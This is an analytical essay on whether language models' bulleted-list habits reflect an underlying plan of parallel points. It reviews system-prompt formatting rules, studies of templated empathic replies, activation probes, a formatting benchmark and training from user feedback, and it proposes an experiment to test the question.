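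This reply has no list formatting, but it makes the same five points in the same order and at about the same length. The word "so" appears three times, but only to connect a fact to an instruction within the same point.

### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

Anthropic has tried restricting lists on a large scale through the *system prompt*, the standing instructions to the model that begin every conversation in its apps. In the autumn 2025 prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic told Claude to write reports, documents and explanations in paragraphs, without bullets or numbered lists, unless the user asked for a list. It also ruled out unrequested lists in casual, empathetic and "advice-driven" conversations, which would cover the nursing question.

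The same prompts included instructions for how Claude should write a list inside a paragraph, such as "some things include: x, y, and z". This removes the bullets and line breaks but keeps the list. A model could follow the instruction exactly and still give the would-be nurse five unconnected points.

Anthropic later relaxed these rules. Drew Breunig's *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) compares the wording for Claude Fable 5 with that for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026 (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026). Breunig used a leaked copy of the 5.1 prompt, but Anthropic also publishes its own copy (Willison, 2026), so anyone can check the text.

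| Subject | Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to use a list | Mainly when the user asks | When the user asks, or when a list is "essential for clarity" | When the user asks, or when a list would "help with clarity" |
| Reports and explanations | Prose, unless the user asks for a list | The same | No separate rule |
| Conversation | No lists in casual, empathetic or advice-driven talk unless the user asks | Prose in typical conversation unless the user asks | No formatting in friendly, personal or emotional talk |
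| Lists inside prose | "x, y, and z" in a sentence | The same | No separate rule |

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also explained why formatting should be left out of personal conversations, saying it makes them feel more formal. These rules could support either format for the nursing question, which is personal but has several sides. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* now lists that model as legacy, behind Fable 5.2, so the current wording may differ again.

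These prompts show what Anthropic wanted, but not what Claude wrote. Breunig calls Fable 5 and Opus 5 terrible writers because "they write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", with curt points packed into dense paragraphs. He partly blames a prompt that discouraged bullets without explaining why. His description is what one would expect if the answers still followed a plan of parallel points without the bullets, but it is one reader's judgement, and he gives no sample answers or counts.

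Another change to the prompt suggests how the wording could have contributed. For Fable 5, Anthropic specified how many web searches to make for each kind of question. For Fable 5.1, it replaced the numbers with an instruction to search as much as necessary and no more. Breunig suspects the model was taking the numbers too literally. A model that takes a rule against bullets just as literally could remove the bullets and change nothing else.

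Researchers could test this through the API, the interface other companies' software uses to access Claude, because Anthropic doesn't apply its app prompts there. They could send one Claude model the same questions with the old list rules, the new ones and none at all. If the dense paragraphs of short points appeared only under the old rules, their wording would be the cause. If the paragraphs also appeared whenever a user asked for prose, the cause would more likely be the model's training.

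### A template made of moves

The most detailed measurements of a template that doesn't depend on layout come from replies to people in distress. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) divided such replies into phrases and labelled each with one of ten tactics, including validating someone's feelings, paraphrasing what they said, giving advice, offering information and sharing a similar experience.

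One sentence can contain several tactics. In "I'm really sorry to hear that you're experiencing this intense rage", the first part expresses emotion and the rest paraphrases the user. Each tactic has a letter, and consecutive phrases that use the same tactic count once, so a reply becomes a short string such as XPVAIAI. Three raters labelled 100 replies and agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One rater then labelled the remaining replies.

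The researchers looked for templates in these strings using regular expressions, a notation for patterns in text. Their basic pattern is `^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`, where `^` means the match must start at the beginning of the reply.

| Part of the pattern | What it matches |
|---|---|
| X? | An expression of emotion, or nothing |
| [PV]+ | One or more phrases that paraphrase or validate, in any order |
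| [XE]? | One expression of emotion or encouragement, or nothing |
| [AIP]+ | One or more phrases of advice, information or paraphrase, in any order |

A reply can match this pattern and then continue differently. The researchers therefore measured the share of replies that matched and how much of each matching reply the pattern covered. They also built a longer template, which adds two more rounds of reassurance followed by advice. Replies that end partway through the longer template still count as matches.

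The researchers developed the patterns on replies to 101 Reddit posts. Three models wrote 303 of these replies, and 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290. The researchers then tested the same patterns on 1,000 new posts, using newer models. For this test, the human replies were the most upvoted Reddit comments of at least 100 words, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling. The bracketed figures in the table show the average share of a matching reply that the pattern covered.

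| Writer | Basic pattern | Longer template |
|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | |
| People with psychology training | 61.0% (46.7%) | 40.3% (81.7%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1% (50.1%) | 83.2% (84.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1% (58.3%) | 85.1% (89.5%) |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.1% (60.1%) | 90.1% (92.1%) |
| **Second study** | | |
| Reddit commenters | 11.7% (44.8%) | 6.4% (90.3%) |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% (49.8%) | 68.9% (87.7%) |
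| Llama 3.3 | 87.9% (55.1%) | 82.9% (91.3%) |
| Qwen3 | 61.9% (35.6%) | 59.9% (81.1%) |

The template doesn't depend on list formatting. One of the paper's examples is GPT-4 Turbo's reply to someone who flew into rages over a video game. It contains six numbered tips with bold headings, most of which give advice and then a reason. The raters labelled the words and ignored the numerals, so the same sentences in paragraphs would produce the same string of labels. The nursing answer would probably match the template with or without its numbers. Its opening remark about a big decision could count as validation, and each of its five points gives information and then advice.

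A model's replies can share a template that is only a sequence of moves. But Gueorguieva and colleagues didn't ask any model to avoid lists, so their study doesn't show whether a template remains when a model is told not to use them.

The basic pattern is also loose. Paraphrase can fill both the second part and the last, so a reply that only validates and then paraphrases will match. Llama 3.3 gave advice in 54.6% of its replies and information in 19.6%, so at most 74.2% contained either. But 87.9% matched the pattern, so at least 13.7% of its replies matched without either. A match is therefore weaker evidence of a shared outline than it might seem from the percentages.

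The gap between people and models depends heavily on which people are compared. The trained writers, whom the researchers had asked for their best empathic response, matched the basic pattern five times as often as the Reddit commenters. Of the commenters, 68.2% talked about their own experience, a tactic that isn't in the template, so a comment that began with "This happened to me too" would fail to match at the first phrase. All the models received the same instruction to act as a peer supporter and write 100 to 150 words, which may have made their replies more alike.

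The labelling in the second study was also less reliable. Claude's labels, checked against the human labels from the first study, had an average F1 score of 0.70 out of 1, and the score for validation, which is central to the pattern, was 0.59. Still, the models matched the pattern more often than people did in both studies, and the first study used only human labels.

A reply can follow the template without being generic. Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that the models often referred back to what the user had written, so someone grieving for a parent and someone afraid of losing a job would get different paraphrases at the same point in the template. But they argue that using one template for every situation means ignoring some of what makes each one different.

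In the first study, 500 people rated the replies and preferred the models'. On a five-point empathy scale, the three models averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, and the trained writers averaged 3.71. The researchers suggest that the template contributed to the high scores, but they didn't rewrite replies to break it, so the cause could be something else. Each rater also saw only four to eight replies, from a mixture of people and models. Someone who talks to the same model every week has more chances to notice the repetition.

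### Whether the shape is settled before the first word

If a model plans its points in advance, some trace of the plan should exist before it starts to write. *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) looked for such traces with *probes*. A probe is a small, separate model trained to predict something from a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

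The researchers recorded a model's activations after it had read a request but before it wrote anything. They then let the model answer, always choosing its most probable next token, and measured a property of the answer. They trained a probe on part of the data to predict this property from the activations, and tested it on requests it hadn't seen. Probes could predict an answer's length, the animal that would appear in a story and the option the model would pick after explaining its reasoning. The probes worked on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also worked on the corresponding base models, though less well for length and other structural properties.

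Dong and colleagues told chat models to start their answers to maths problems with "Step 1:" and used probes to predict how many steps would follow. The predictions correlated strongly with the real number. Probes trained on one set of problems also worked on another, though less accurately. The researchers didn't try to predict whether an answer would be a list, and this was the closest they came.

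This doesn't prove that the models had planned their steps. A probe may detect features of the question that tend to go with longer answers, just as a teacher could guess from a maths problem's difficulty how many steps it will take. Even if the activations do contain a forecast of the answer, the model may not use it when it writes. Dong and colleagues say that whether these representations influence the output is still an open question.

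The story experiment is a reason to doubt that a plan stays fixed. Probes predicted the animal well at the start of the answer, less well in the middle, and better again just before the model named it. The researchers interpret this as the model outlining early, then writing more locally, then returning to the overall plan. If the number of points in an advice answer behaved similarly, the model would have time to change that number while writing.

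Asking a model about its plans is less reliable than using a probe. When the researchers asked chat models to estimate the length of their answers, the estimates were much less accurate than the probes' predictions. A model's statement that it had intended to make five points would therefore be weak evidence of that intention.

To apply the method to lists, researchers could train a probe to predict how many parallel points an answer will contain, then use it on requests that forbid bullets. Because a model's activations after reading a given request are the same each time, the probe would have to predict the average number of points across several sampled answers. The researchers could then shift the activations in the direction associated with fewer points. If the model then wrote a more connected answer, that would be evidence that the activations help determine the answer's shape. The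 shift might also just shorten the answer, so the researchers would need to check length too.

### How well format corrections hold

*ReFormBench* tests whether models can depart from their usual formatting on request. Ten models first answered 910 questions without formatting instructions, and the researchers recorded which of 66 features each answer had. They then added three formatting requirements at a time to the same questions. A requirement opposes a model's default if it forbids a feature the model had used or demands one it hadn't. For example, "no bullets" opposes the default of a model that answered with bullets, but not of one that answered in paragraphs.

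A correction succeeded only if it held in every version of the question that included it. A model failed if it avoided bullets when the other requirements concerned headings but used bullets again when the other requirements concerned the ending. Depending on the model, 55% to 80% of single corrections held, as did 16% to 50% of sets of three. Kimi K3 did best on both, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

These rates are probably lower than users would see, because the researchers discarded the instructions that were easiest for models to follow. In a separate experiment, Qwen3.6-27B received the requirements one at a time. It met 86.8% of those that opposed its default and 91.3% of those that matched it. These results suggest that defaults make correction somewhat harder, but that this model could usually override them. With three requirements in one request, the rates fell to about 84% and 87%.

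So an instruction can remove most formatting habits, at least when the request is simple. But the benchmark provides little evidence about the organisation underneath. Its catalogue of features includes the multipart framework, a fixed set of sections on parallel dimensions. Of the 15,000 requirements, 18 demand this feature and only two forbid it. The judges also checked only whether answers met the formatting requirements, not the quality of the content. The invented paragraph about nursing would pass a ban on bullets even though it keeps all five points.

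### Learning from complaints

An instruction lasts for one conversation, or for as long as a setting stays in place. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model on what users say after reading its answers. Suppose a user replies, "Too many bullets, just tell me." The model goes back over its original answer with that complaint in view, and the method compares the probability of each token with and without it:

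Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)]

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, o is the user's next message, and yᵢ is a token in the answer. If a bullet had a probability of 0.6 before the user's complaint and 0.15 after, A is ln(0.15 / 0.6), or about −1.39, and training makes that bullet less likely. If the user's next message is about something else, the two probabilities are usually close, so training changes little.

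In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated users with different dislikes. One disliked long lists and heavy Markdown and wanted short, plain answers. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters learned three preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each, and kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. In another experiment, a smaller model adapted to a simulated user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. After 50 interactions, a judge model preferred its summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's taste reversed, the model quickly adapted its style.

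A style that 50 messages can change looks more like a habit than a fixed plan. But the researchers told the judge to consider only style, tone, formatting, length and complexity, so an answer could win by being shorter and plainer while still giving its points equal weight and leaving them unconnected. The users were simulated, and real people are less consistent and often don't say what bothered them.

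What the model learns also depends on what the user complains about. In an example from the paper, the user asks for a more formal version of an email, and the method strongly penalises words such as "Hey" and "Quick". A complaint about bullets would probably affect the numerals and asterisks most. Once the model has written "1.", a heading such as "Finances" is a likely continuation whether or not the user dislikes lists, so the training would probably penalise it little. The result could be the same five points in plain text, as with reward models that developers have corrected for list marks. A complaint such as "You haven't told me which of these matters most" might change the organisation more, but Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't test one like it.

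### Banning bullets and measuring what is left

A direct test would give one model decisions like the nurse's and the café owner's, along with several facts about each asker. The model would answer each question three times: once with no formatting instruction, once with a ban on bullets, numerals, headings and bold, and once with the same ban plus a request to say which consideration matters most and how the others depend on it. The empathy study shows why the choice of human writers for comparison matters, so people who know the subject should also answer in prose, with the same facts and instructions as the model.

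Raters would measure parallelism by counting the points they could cross out without changing the rest. The nursing answer has five such points, and so does its prose version. Counting words such as "because" and "so" would be quicker, but it would make the prose version look more connected than it is.

To measure ranking, researchers would ask several readers which consideration the answer treats as most important. If an answer gives five points equal weight and readers choose at random, two readers will agree 20% of the time. But many readers may pick whichever point comes first. When the points are removable, the researchers can shuffle them for each reader so that order alone can't produce agreement.

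To measure specificity, the researchers would run the swap test on one relevant fact, such as whether the would-be nurse's savings cover one year or three, and check whether the recommendation changed. A model's answers vary even when the question stays the same, so they would also need repeated answers to the original question for comparison.

If the list is only a formatting habit, the ban alone should lower the share of removable points and make readers agree more often on which point is the main one. If the answer follows a plan of parallel points, both measures should barely change. Specificity could rise or fall, since a well-connected argument can still ignore the asker's savings. The third version of the request would show whether a different instruction can work where the ban doesn't. If readers agree on the main point only when the user requested one, a user who dislikes lists would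 do better to ask for a recommendation than for paragraphs.
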